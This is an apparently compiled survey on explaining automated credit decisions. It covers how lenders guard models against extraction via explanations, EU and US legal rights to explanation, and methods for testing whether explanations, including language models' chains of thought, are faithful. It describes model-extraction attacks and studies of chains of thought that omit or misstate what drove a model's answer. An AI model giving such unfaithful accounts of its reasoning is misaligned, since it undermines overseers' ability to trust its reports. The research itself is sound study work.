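Private training protects earlier borrowers on the first two routes if the bank computes its explanations from the private model alone. The same condition applies to a published surrogate, and a tree fitted to real customers' records would not meet it. Private training doesn't protect against a developer who can already read the training data, and it doesn't protect the woman if somebody steals her report. Her privacy depends more on who can open the file and how long the bank keeps it.

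## Explaining decisions while keeping the model secret

A bank can protect its borrowers' records and still reveal its lending rule, because every true reason it gives for refusing a loan discloses part of that rule. Suppose it tells a rejected applicant that it refuses everyone with an income under $5,000. This explains the refusal, but it would also show a competitor posing as an applicant how the bank will treat everyone below that income.

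The bank could make its model harder to copy by giving vague or inaccurate reasons. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, worry that secrecy pushes lenders to do this. Some models are simple enough for people to read the reasons for a decision directly from them. Because those reasons are faithful, they also help anyone trying to copy the model, so a lender may prefer a complicated model with unreliable explanations. Accuracy does little to justify that choice. On three credit datasets, a simple model classified 71.3%, 75.5% and 84.4% of new cases correctly, compared with 73.0%, 76.5% and 83.3% for the better of two complicated models.

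### True reasons that reveal less

Zhong and colleagues propose Faithful Defense, a method for decision sets, which are unordered collections of rules. Each rule has one or more conditions. A lender using such a model refuses any applicant who meets all the conditions of at least one rule, and explains only its refusals. Any decision tree can be written as a decision set, and so can many of the points-based models that lenders use.

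Let $r$ be the set of conditions in a rule that the applicant meets, and $e$ the set of conditions in the explanation. Zhong and colleagues call the explanation faithful if

$$r \subseteq e$$

The explanation must therefore contain every condition of the rule, but it may add others that are true of the applicant. In the paper's example, the rule is "income under 5K" and the explanation is "income under 5K and age at most 20". The model refuses everyone who fits that description, but the explanation leaves out that the model also refuses older people with the same income. The explanation can also omit any other rules the applicant meets, provided the lender warns her that there may be further reasons.

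The lender chooses the extra conditions so that the explanation covers as few people as possible:

$$\min_{A \subseteq C_q,\ |A| \le l} \left|\{x \in X : x \text{ meets every condition in } r \cup A\}\right|$$

Here $X$ is the lender's dataset, $C_q$ is the set of other conditions true of the applicant, $A$ is the set of conditions to add, and $l$ is the maximum number of conditions the lender will add. Suppose 1,000 people in the data have incomes under 5K, and the applicant is 19, is unemployed and has little savings. If the age condition rules out 800 of the 1,000 people, unemployment rules out 600 and low savings rules out 300, a lender adding one condition would choose age, and the explanation would then cover only 200 people.

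When there is more than one condition to add, each new condition is useful only if it rules out people the earlier ones left in. Choosing the conditions is then a maximum coverage problem, in which one picks a limited number of sets that together contain as many items as possible. Here each set is the people that one condition rules out. Finding the best choice can be slow, though a solver usually took seconds in the experiments. A greedy method, which repeatedly adds the condition that rules out the most remaining people, usually took under a tenth of a second. It is guaranteed to rule out at least 63% as many people as the best choice. If the solution is shorter than the length limit, the lender can fill the remaining space with randomly chosen conditions that are true of the applicant.

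With Faithful Defense, the lender also reuses an earlier explanation if it fits the new applicant. A competitor who submits a slightly altered application and gets the same explanation learns nothing more about the rule. This reuse also means that the explanation an applicant receives depends partly on who applied before her.

### What a competitor still learns

Zhong and colleagues tested the method against attackers who could submit 2,000 applications and knew how each feature was distributed on its own. One attacker submitted random applications that no earlier explanation covered. Another used active learning to pick the most informative applications. The third changed an important feature to a value just outside the explanation, such as savings of $5,001 when the explanation said "at most $5,000". Each attacker trained a copy of the model on the replies, and the copy automatically refused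 any applicant who fitted an explanation the attacker had collected.

On all three datasets and against every attacker, Faithful Defense's explanations covered fewer of the refused people than either the full rule or the rule with random conditions added. On the two larger datasets, with 10,459 and 1,000 people, the attackers' copies of the model also usually made more mistakes. Some were no better than copies made without any explanations, so in those cases the explanations leaked almost no additional information about the model. The advantage was less clear on the smallest dataset, which had 480 people.

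None of these attackers tried to separate the real conditions from the added ones. A competitor who knew the method could submit two applications that differ only in age, one for a 19-year-old and one for a 50-year-old. If the explanations share only "income under 5K", that is probably the real rule. Reusing explanations would not prevent this comparison, because the 19-year-old's explanation does not fit the 50-year-old.

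When Zhong and colleagues used LIME's explanations as rules for refusing people, those rules wrongly covered 20%, 16% and 3% of the people the three models had approved. Faithful Defense's explanations covered none of them because, by definition, anyone who fits a faithful explanation also fits the model's real rule. However, against the attacker who altered important features, Faithful Defense sometimes protected the model slightly less well than LIME after about 1,000 queries. The attacker could safely build true explanations into the copy of the model, whereas LIME's errors made the copy worse.

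### Whether the added condition is a reason

Someone who reads "income under 5K and age at most 20" may reasonably conclude that she should apply again at 21. If her income hasn't changed, the lender will refuse her again, because her age made no difference. She might also accuse the lender of age discrimination even though its model never considered her age.

Zhong and colleagues reply that the lender could split the rule in two: "income under 5K and age at most 20" and "income under 5K and age over 20". A lender is free to write its model this way. The new model would make exactly the same decisions as the old one, and the applicant would receive the rule that applied to her as the explanation.

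The reply is correct, but it would justify adding almost any fact the lender holds about her. It also shows that the conditions in a rule depend partly on how somebody chose to write the model. A better test of whether a fact mattered is to change it and see whether the decision changes. Changing her age doesn't change the decision in either version of the model. Faithful Defense therefore guarantees a true statement about whom the model refuses, but not an accurate account of why it refused her. With up to three added conditions, as in the main experiments, she can't tell which conditions to act on.

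Zhong and colleagues say their method does not aim to provide recourse, meaning advice on how to get a different decision. They argue that applicants often can't change the relevant facts, that lenders don't know what a change would require of an applicant, and that advice would reveal which features the model uses. Yet they also list improving one's situation among the benefits of their explanations. The explanations are better suited to checking the lender's data. If the lender tells a 43-year-old that she is at most 20, she knows its records are wrong.

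### Noisy counterfactuals and query limits

A lender that wants to offer recourse can try to make its counterfactuals less useful to someone trying to copy its model. In *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*, Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024) produce counterfactuals with a generator, a network that learns to alter a record so that the model's decision changes. They train the generator with differential privacy so that the counterfactuals do not resemble the training data too closely.

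In *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance*, Ezzeddine, Akel and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on a model that predicts whether an area's house prices are above the median. Guessing would be right about half the time. The table shows how often the copy agreed with the original as the noise in the generator increased.

| Noise level | Agreement with 50 queries | Agreement with 1,000 queries |
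|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 72% |

At the highest noise level, the attacker learned nothing useful from 50 queries. With 1,000 queries, however, the attacker's copy of the model did slightly better than one made from 50 ordinary counterfactuals, so the noise mainly delayed the attack.

The damage to the explanations was much greater. Following a counterfactual raised the model's probability for the desired outcome by an average of 0.488 without noise, but by only 0.055 at the highest noise level. An applicant with a 30% chance of approval would on average move to 79% with the ordinary advice and to about 36% with the noisy advice, so she would usually still be refused. The noisy counterfactuals also looked less like real records, and their error on the study's measure of realism was about ten times as high.

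Adding noise to the model's own training reduced agreement further. With a little noise in training, the copy reached at most 76% agreement using ordinary counterfactuals and 70% using noisy ones. As in other tests of private training, accuracy also fell, from 94% to 85% on a second dataset at the highest noise level.

Differential privacy gives no guarantee against copying, so the protection seems to come mainly from the counterfactuals being worse. In 2020, Aïvodji and colleagues predicted this trade-off between realistic explanations and protection from copying. They also considered watermarks, hidden patterns that help an owner recognise a stolen model. A watermark does little against a competitor who uses the copy only internally, where the owner can't examine it.

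Query limits also appear, from the table, to protect the model less than one might hope. Without noise, cutting the attacker's queries by 95% reduced agreement by only ten percentage points. A limit still barely affects honest applicants, who usually need only one explanation each, but it does little to protect a linear model, which one or two queries can reveal.

A lender can also vary the explanation by recipient, giving the applicant a short account and showing the full model only to a regulator or court. This hides the model from competitors who pose as applicants, without adding noise to anyone's explanation. Support for this approach comes more from legal argument than from experiments. Its weakness is that the applicant has to trust someone else to check that the short account is true.

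### The Austrian credit-score case

The need for such a check became clear in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions.

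The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to provide this information. The agency went to court, saying that a trade secret excused it from telling CK anything more. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the agency claimed secrecy for its calculation logic and its exact data sources. An Austrian court ruled against the agency in 2019. The agency disclosed nothing further, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling.

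CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert. The expert wanted the agency to disclose the data it had used about her, the formula, the value it gave to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the disclosures. The court had good reason to want a check, because the score the agency had shown CK indicated very good credit standing, while the actual assessment had found her unable to pay €10 a month.

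The Court of Justice held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation. However complex the system is, the agency must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data, concisely and in a way that lets her understand which of her data it used. The Court tied this to her right to contest the decision, which she can't do without knowing the reasons for it. It also held that the agency had to explain why the actual result differed from the one it had given her.

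Neither the algorithm nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because most people could not understand them. An explanation therefore has to be comprehensible as well as faithful. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which would also help a competitor.

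Faithful Defense fits poorly with this ruling. If a lender cites an applicant's age in its explanation when the model ignored it, she may misunderstand which of her data the model used. The added conditions also hide what would have changed the result. A lender that ran the split model could argue that it did use her age, but the judgment does not settle whether that argument would succeed.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. Disclosure can be full or partial, but a trade secret does not justify refusing all information. The Court therefore rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

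This is tiered access with an independent check. The GDPR already gives data protection authorities the power to demand the information they need, and binds their staff to secrecy. The ruling settles who decides the conflict, but not how much any company must reveal. It also gives the authority or court the difficult job of checking whether a short explanation matches a complicated model.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

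The GDPR right that CK used covers decisions made solely by automated means. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act can also apply when a person makes the decision based on an AI system's output. The text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* entitles the affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also be listed as high-risk in the Act's Annex III, which includes most AI used to assess creditworthiness. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

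Article 86's starting date is unclear. The Act has applied generally since 2 August 2026, and Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, lists no later date for Article 86. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 therefore formally applies now, but the classification it depends on does not yet apply. The amending regulation does not resolve this. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* simply gives the leasing industry December 2027 as the start date for the provisions on stand-alone high-risk systems.

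Under the amended transitional rules, the Act covers a high-risk system already in use before the postponed date only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A private bank that keeps its existing credit model largely unchanged could therefore have no duty under Article 86, though it would still have its duties under the GDPR.

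National courts have asked the Court of Justice about Article 86. Covington's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) reports that in Case C-806/24, a Bulgarian court asked whether a consumer can demand an explanation or the algorithm itself, and whether a court can order a company to produce its source code. According to EU Law Radar, Case C-245/25 concerns whether it is enough for an expert to verify the system's result using professional skill and experience. This would reassure the person that somebody had checked the result, but it would not tell her the reasons for it. Smith wrote in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (May 2026) that neither case could yet succeed under Article 86.

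BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of European consumer groups, argues that the reasoning in CK's case should guide Article 86 too. BEUC wants explanations that help people recognise legal breaches, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight. A list of influential features would rarely reveal either. It also wants companies to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse to explain one.

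### American notices and the limits of technical explanations

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons in an adverse-action notice. Zhong and colleagues quote Rohit Chopra, who headed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2022, as saying that a lender has this duty even if it uses an algorithm it doesn't understand. They conclude that the law requires completely faithful explanations but not recourse.

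The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, has long required lenders that rely on a credit-scoring system to give only reasons that relate to factors the system actually scored. A condition that Faithful Defense added from outside the model would seem to break this rule. The commentary also lets a lender name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant. A notice that lists only "length of employment" reveals much less to a competitor than a counterfactual does, but it also tells the applicant much less about what to change.

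Researchers disagree about whether explanation methods can meet such legal duties. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) scores methods on properties derived from several articles of the AI Act, including Article 86. Methods with strong faithfulness and robustness repeatedly ranked near the top, and the paper rates SHAP as more reliable but slower than LIME. These rankings depend on the paper's reading of the Act, and they don't measure whether anyone could use the explanations to contest a decision. Zhong and colleagues object that Shapley values show how important each feature was without showing how the model combined the features.

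*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) finds the technical methods inadequate for credit scoring and calls for "justifiable AI", a term connected with supplying the legal rationale or evidence for a decision. The woman can learn from a SHAP report that her income lowered her score by two points, but not whether the bank was entitled to count her income that way, which may be what she wants to dispute. But a bank could write a sound legal justification for a refusal that its model made for some other reason, so she would still need a faithful account of what the model did.

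## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An applicant who wants a faithful account of her refusal also needs a way to tell whether she has received one. Nobody has the model's actual reasoning in readable form, so the explanation can't be compared with it directly. Every test of faithfulness therefore measures something else that should accompany a faithful explanation, such as whether the decision changes when the features it cites are removed from the input.

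Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on people's opinions of an explanation. People can't judge whether an explanation matches a model they don't understand, and if they understood the model they wouldn't need the explanation. Their opinions instead measure plausibility, which is whether the reasons seem sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject comparisons with reasons that people have marked as correct, because those show what the model should have done. When a model makes a mistake, a faithful explanation has to show the bad reasoning behind it.

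Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's prediction is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the explanations that highlight words and make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model made its predictions.

They expect almost any method to fail a strict yes-or-no test. An explanation leaves out most of what the model does, so it must misdescribe the model on some inputs, and a determined researcher will find such an input. They therefore want to know how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering.

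### Deleting the highlighted words

The most common tests delete part of the input. DeYoung and colleagues (2020), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for explanations that highlight words in a text. If $p(x)$ is the probability the model gives its answer on the full text $x$, and $R$ is the set of highlighted words, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } R)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(R \text{ alone})$$

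Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.90 on the full text, 0.35 without the highlighted words and 0.80 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the highlighted words are removed, which is 0.55. A high value is good because it means the answer depended on those words. Sufficiency is the drop when only the highlighted words are kept, which is 0.10, and a low value is good because it means they were nearly enough on their own. Highlighting the whole text would give a perfect sufficiency of zero, so these scores are comparable only between explanations of similar length.

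An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with a low income or a high debt, and an applicant has both. An explanation that cites only her income has perfect sufficiency, but its comprehensiveness is zero because her debt alone would still get her refused. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that deletion tests rely on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently. They describe this assumption without endorsing it.

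Infidelity, a measure from Yeh and colleagues (2019), also takes account of the numbers in a feature attribution. It changes the input by some amount $I$ and compares the change in output that the attribution $\phi$ predicts with the one that occurs:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(\phi \cdot I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\right)^2\right]$$

The gradient of the bank's linear score, (2, −3), predicts every change exactly, so its infidelity is zero. The gradient's predictions are much less accurate if the bank converts the score into a probability of approval. At the woman's record, the gradient for income is then 0.09, which predicts that another £15,000 would raise her probability by about 0.14. The actual rise is 0.45, from 0.05 to 0.50. The gradient is still the correct slope at her record, so whether it counts as faithful depends on how large a change the test makes.

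A raw deletion score is also hard to interpret, because deleting almost any words can harm a model's performance. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) therefore compares the words an explanation highlights with 50 random sets of the same size. It tests attention and gradient explanations of seven language models on four tasks, for 56 combinations. In 18, the highlighted words preserved the prediction less well than most random sets. Most of these failures involved gradients, which often gave the highest scores to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence.

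### Unnatural inputs and retraining

A text with most of its words missing is unlike anything the model saw in training. If the model's predicted probability falls, this may be because the text is unfamiliar rather than because important words are missing. The words can be replaced instead of deleted, but this can change the test's result.

Basu and Chakraborty give the example of "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model rates as positive with a probability of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for an empty text. The explanation highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words lowers the probability to 0.72, so the two highlighted words preserve 79% of the difference. Replacing the other words with random words from other texts lowers it to 0.61, so the highlighted words preserve only 39%.

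The largest gap came from a small Llama model judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its attention explanations beat 86% of random sets under deletion but only 43% under replacement. For a Qwen model on the same task, both figures were about 77%. Basu and Chakraborty treat agreement between the two tests as strong evidence and a gap as a measure of uncertainty. Replacement isn't neutral either, since the new words may add information.

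Hooker and colleagues (2019) tried to solve the problem by retraining the model. Their method, ROAR, removes the pixels marked as most important in the explanation from every image, trains a new model on the altered images and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained on images with missing pixels, its accuracy should not fall merely because the test images differ from its training data.

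After retraining, the test concerns a different model. Suppose a bank's data contains both salary and income tax, and its model uses only salary. An explanation that cites salary is correct, but a model retrained without salary could use income tax instead and lose almost no accuracy. The correct explanation would then fail the test. F-Fidelity, a newer method, fine-tunes the existing model on altered inputs instead of training a new one. Basu and Chakraborty object that this still tests how faithful the explanation would be if the model could handle altered inputs, while an auditor needs to know how faithful it is to the model in use.

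### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. After each step, they recomputed the saliency maps for the same inputs. Randomizing the weights removes what the network learned, so an explanation that depends on that learning should change.

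Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals, barely changed after the upper layers were randomized. They mostly traced the edges of objects, which an edge detector could do without a classifier. Such a map can look convincing because the edges belong to the object the model predicted.

In another version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a model on randomly shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a normally trained model. Both versions assume that an explanation should differ between models that have learned different things. They can expose a bad method, but passing them doesn't show that a method is faithful. A method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also pass, because different weights would produce different noise.

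### Planting the answer

Researchers can also construct a case in which they know the right explanation. They might add a small mark to every training photograph of a dog, train a classifier, and check whether the explanation highlights the mark. The test assumes that the classifier relies on the mark. If it learned to recognise ears instead, an explanation that highlights ears would be faithful but fail the test.

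A transparent model removes that doubt. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, used decision trees to test four faithfulness measures. The trees predicted a number that depended on how many circles, squares and crosses an image contained. Each explanation highlighted the pixels that the tree had checked to make its prediction, so Miró-Nicolau and colleagues expected perfect scores.

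None of the measures gave a perfect score. On images with a black background, two measures based on correlation averaged 0.79 and 0.78, where 1 is perfect, and a third, based on deleting regions, averaged 0.22. On textured backgrounds, where altered pixels look more out of place, the two correlation measures fell to 0.30 and 0.49. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that the measures are not reliable enough for real use.

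The benchmark may account for some of the missing points. The explanations identified the right pixels, but their importance scores came from the criterion the tree uses to choose its splits, which may not match each pixel's effect on the output for that image. The region measure averages the falls in the output, and this average is not guaranteed to be 1 even for a perfect explanation. The drop in scores on textured backgrounds is better evidence of a problem, because the explanations came from the trees in the same way on both sets of images.

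### Changing the model's internal activations

A test can also change a model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Finding information in the activations does not show that the model uses it. Lyu and colleagues cite evidence that language models encode grammatical features even when irrelevant to the task. To find out whether the model uses a feature, a researcher has to change it and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

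*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests SHAP on 116 internal features of a language model. It "steers" each feature by pushing the activations in that feature's direction, then compares the effects with the features' SHAP scores. In the linear version of the experiment, SHAP's importance ranking had a correlation of 0.26 with the effects of steering. For the direction of the effect, the correlation was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The weights of a simple linear classifier predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

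SHAP therefore gave a rough idea of which features mattered but not of which way they pushed the output. Its importance ranking did better when steering affected only the last token (a word or piece of a word) than when it affected all of them. Steering can also push a model into states that never occur in normal use, so the objection to unnatural inputs also applies to interventions inside the model.

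### The dispute over attention

Many language-processing networks have an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight and passes on a weighted average of the words' internal representations. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace disputed that these weights explain a model's predictions, even though they are part of its calculation. They found that the weights often correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out. For many texts, they also found a very different set of weights that produced almost the same prediction.

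Suppose "gorgeous" and "seductive" each have a representation worth 2 points towards a positive review. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 2, and so do weights of 0.1 and 0.9. A reader would conclude that "gorgeous" mattered more in the first case and "seductive" in the second, although the output is identical.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that no trained model had produced the alternative weights. A network learns its attention together with its other parameters, so changing the weights for one text doesn't show that a whole model could learn to produce the new ones. They trained complete models to match the original model's predictions while attending to different words. This was harder than altering the weights one text at a time. On some of the datasets, giving every word equal weight worked about as well as the learned attention, so those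 datasets were a poor test of whether attention explains anything. They also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

Jacovi and Goldberg trace the disagreement to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace assumed that a model reasons similarly when it makes similar decisions on similar inputs, so its explanations should be similar too. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the assumption that two models with the same predictions reason the same way. Either assumption can fail, since two banks could refuse exactly the same people for different reasons.

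Whether attention weights are faithful therefore depends on the definition of faithfulness. The weights in the film review are unfaithful if a faithful explanation must be the only one that fits the output, but faithful if it only has to describe something the model calculated. Even under the second definition, they may not show how much each word mattered.

### How far the measures agree

According to Sarpong and Commey, Tomsett and colleagues found in 2020 that several popular faithfulness measures correlated only weakly with each other, and that the method ranked highest by one measure often ranked last by another. Newer evidence is more mixed. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) applied 17 measures of explanation quality to 13 explanation methods for models that read documents. They found moderate to strong agreement among several faithfulness measures, but judged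 the infidelity and monotonicity measures unreliable.

Agreement is weaker evidence when the measures work in similar ways. Occlusion ranked as the most faithful method overall in tests by Saifullah and colleagues, but it had a built-in advantage. It scores a feature by hiding it and recording the change in output, which is close to what a deletion test does.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proved that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in conflicting orders. Its example has four features and a model output of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1.

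| Explanation | Scores for the four features | Top two features | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Explanation A matches the four separate effects exactly, so it has the best infidelity score. But the features also work in combination, and features 1 and 2 are almost useless without the others. Explanation B has the best sufficiency score, and explanation C has the best comprehensiveness score.

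Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of these measures is wrong. A list of important features could mean that the model needed them, that they were enough, or that their scores predict what happens when the features change. Researchers have to decide which meaning they intend before they can test whether an explanation is true.

The choice matters for the notices that American lenders send to applicants they refuse. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with the largest Shapley values, measured against an approved applicant. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to her risk score, but neither adds any alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley method credits 2 points to each of the first two problems, so a notice with two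 reasons would name missed payments and recent applications. But fixing either the short history or the heavy credit use would remove all 4 points. And if the lender's figure for her credit use were wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

Ranking problems by the effect of fixing each one alone can fail too. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing only one changes nothing, so neither appears to matter. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a universal rule, but they find good reasons to compare a refused applicant with someone who was only just approved, because a notice should show where she fell short of the standard.

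Different measures also give conflicting results for a language model's chain of thought, the step-by-step text it writes before its answer. One popular test inserts a hint into the question and counts the text as unfaithful if the hint changed the answer but the text doesn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving something out is different from giving a false account. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed this test counted as faithful under other measures.

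The measures seem to have something in common. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) compares measures that alter the text with measures that alter the knowledge stored in the model. Training a model to do better on the first kind also improved its results on the second in 40 of 48 cases. However, Sun (2026) concludes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that no single measure is enough for every task.

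### Catching explanations known to be unfaithful

Measures that agree could still share the same mistake, so a better check is to apply them to explanations whose faithfulness is already known. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) creates such explanations by editing facts stored in language models. Suppose one copy of a model is edited to identify Rihanna as a researcher and another to identify her as a lawyer. Both answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. For each copy, a good measure should give the faithful explanation a higher score than the unfaithful one.

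In tests of seven measures on four tasks with two models, no measure did better than chance every time. The most reliable was paraphrasing, which rewords the reasoning and checks that the answer stays the same. It did significantly better than chance in five of eight tests. Another measure, which replaces the reasoning with dots, picked the faithful explanation on the fact-checking task 82% of the time with one model and 28% with the other. Measures that give only a yes or no scored close to zero because the benchmark counts a tie between the two explanations as a failure.

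These results depend on the edits having worked. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava tested whether the edited model assigned a higher probability to the faithful explanation in each pair than to the other one. On the analogy task it did so in fewer than half of the pairs, so the answers treated as correct there are doubtful. On the fact-checking task the edits worked almost every time, but the measures were inconsistent there too.

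In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) designed tasks in which the output shows which intermediate steps the model must have carried out. They used these tasks, rather than editing, to label 3,066 chains of thought from ten models. Most faithfulness measures scored close to chance against these labels. The best reached an AUC of 0.70, where guessing gives 0.5, and results were worse on longer chains.

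A measure of faithfulness can do worse than chance. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.35 for a measure that removes reasoning steps and checks whether the answer changes, which means it usually scored unfaithful chains higher than faithful ones. This is probably because a model that really solved the problem can work out the answer again without the missing steps, so its reasoning looks unimportant. People supplied the labels in this test, which Jacovi and Goldberg advise against. But the 2026 paper notes that Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found related measures doing worse than chance, using labels that came from the design of the tasks.

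Controls like Basu and Chakraborty's random words are also useful here. One recent test makes a model unlearn the content of its reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the test with irrelevant knowledge and with shuffled words, and still got substantial faithfulness scores. Part of the original score must therefore come from the damage that unlearning does to the model.

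### Models simple enough to explain themselves

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) proposes avoiding the problem by using models that people can read directly. If an explanation matched a complicated model perfectly, it could replace the model. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong about one applicant in ten, and applicants can't tell whether the explanation is wrong about them. Rudin also denies that complicated models are generally more accurate on data with meaningful features, such as credit records. Later credit experiments by Zhong, Chen and Rudin support this, since a simple model did about as well as complicated ones.

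Jacovi and Goldberg reply that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody tests it. Researchers had made that claim about attention before the 2019 dispute. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning applies less to a short list of rules that makes the decision by itself than to one readable part of a large network.

Transparency also doesn't guarantee that people will understand the model. The decision trees that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used were completely transparent, but their explanations were a few pixels scattered across the image. Even when people can read a model, it may not be clear which reasons belong in a short notice. In the example of the applicant with four problems, everyone can see how many points each one adds, but it is still unclear which two the lender should name.

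The proposal is hardest to apply to language models, which are far too large to read. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tries to build the conditions for a valid test into training. It calls an attribution faithful if its scores predict the effects of specified changes to the input within a set tolerance, and if the model was trained on inputs changed in that way. For example, text with hidden words should no longer be unfamiliar to a model that regularly saw such text during training. Unlike ROAR, this approach tests the same model that is in use, but the definition covers only the kinds of change that the model's developers included.

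## What makes an explanation convincing, and how it can mislead

A refused applicant usually can't run any of these tests herself. She reads the bank's reasons and decides whether they make sense, which is a judgment of plausibility.

### Overlap scores and ratings

One way to measure plausibility is to compare an explanation with reasons that people marked in advance. Suppose a model classifies the hotel review "friendly staff, but the room was cold and filthy" as negative. People mark "room", "cold" and "filthy" as the reasons, while the explanation highlights "friendly", "but", "cold" and "filthy". If $H$ is the set of words people marked and $E$ the set of highlighted words, a common score is the intersection over union:

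$$\frac{|H \cap E|}{|H \cup E|} = \frac{2}{5} = 0.4$$

The sets share two of the five different words they contain. Of 181 papers from 2014 to 2020 that proposed an explanation method and evaluated it quantitatively, 68 measured plausibility, the most popular of twelve criteria (Jin and colleagues, 2023, *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*).

An overlap score doesn't show whether anybody would be convinced. It also counts "friendly" as a mistake, even though the model may have used that word. A similar problem arises when researchers compare a heat map of a medical image with the outline of a lesion. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) suggests that a full evaluation may also need to credit indirect cues elsewhere in the image.

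Researchers can instead ask readers to rate an explanation. In a study that Jin and colleagues reanalysed, neurosurgeons scored from 0 to 10 how closely a heat map matched their clinical judgment. Ratings like these don't test whether the explanation is accurate. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), a rubric for rating explanations, lets raters mark an explanation down if its evidence seems implausible, but it doesn't cover whether the evidence is true.

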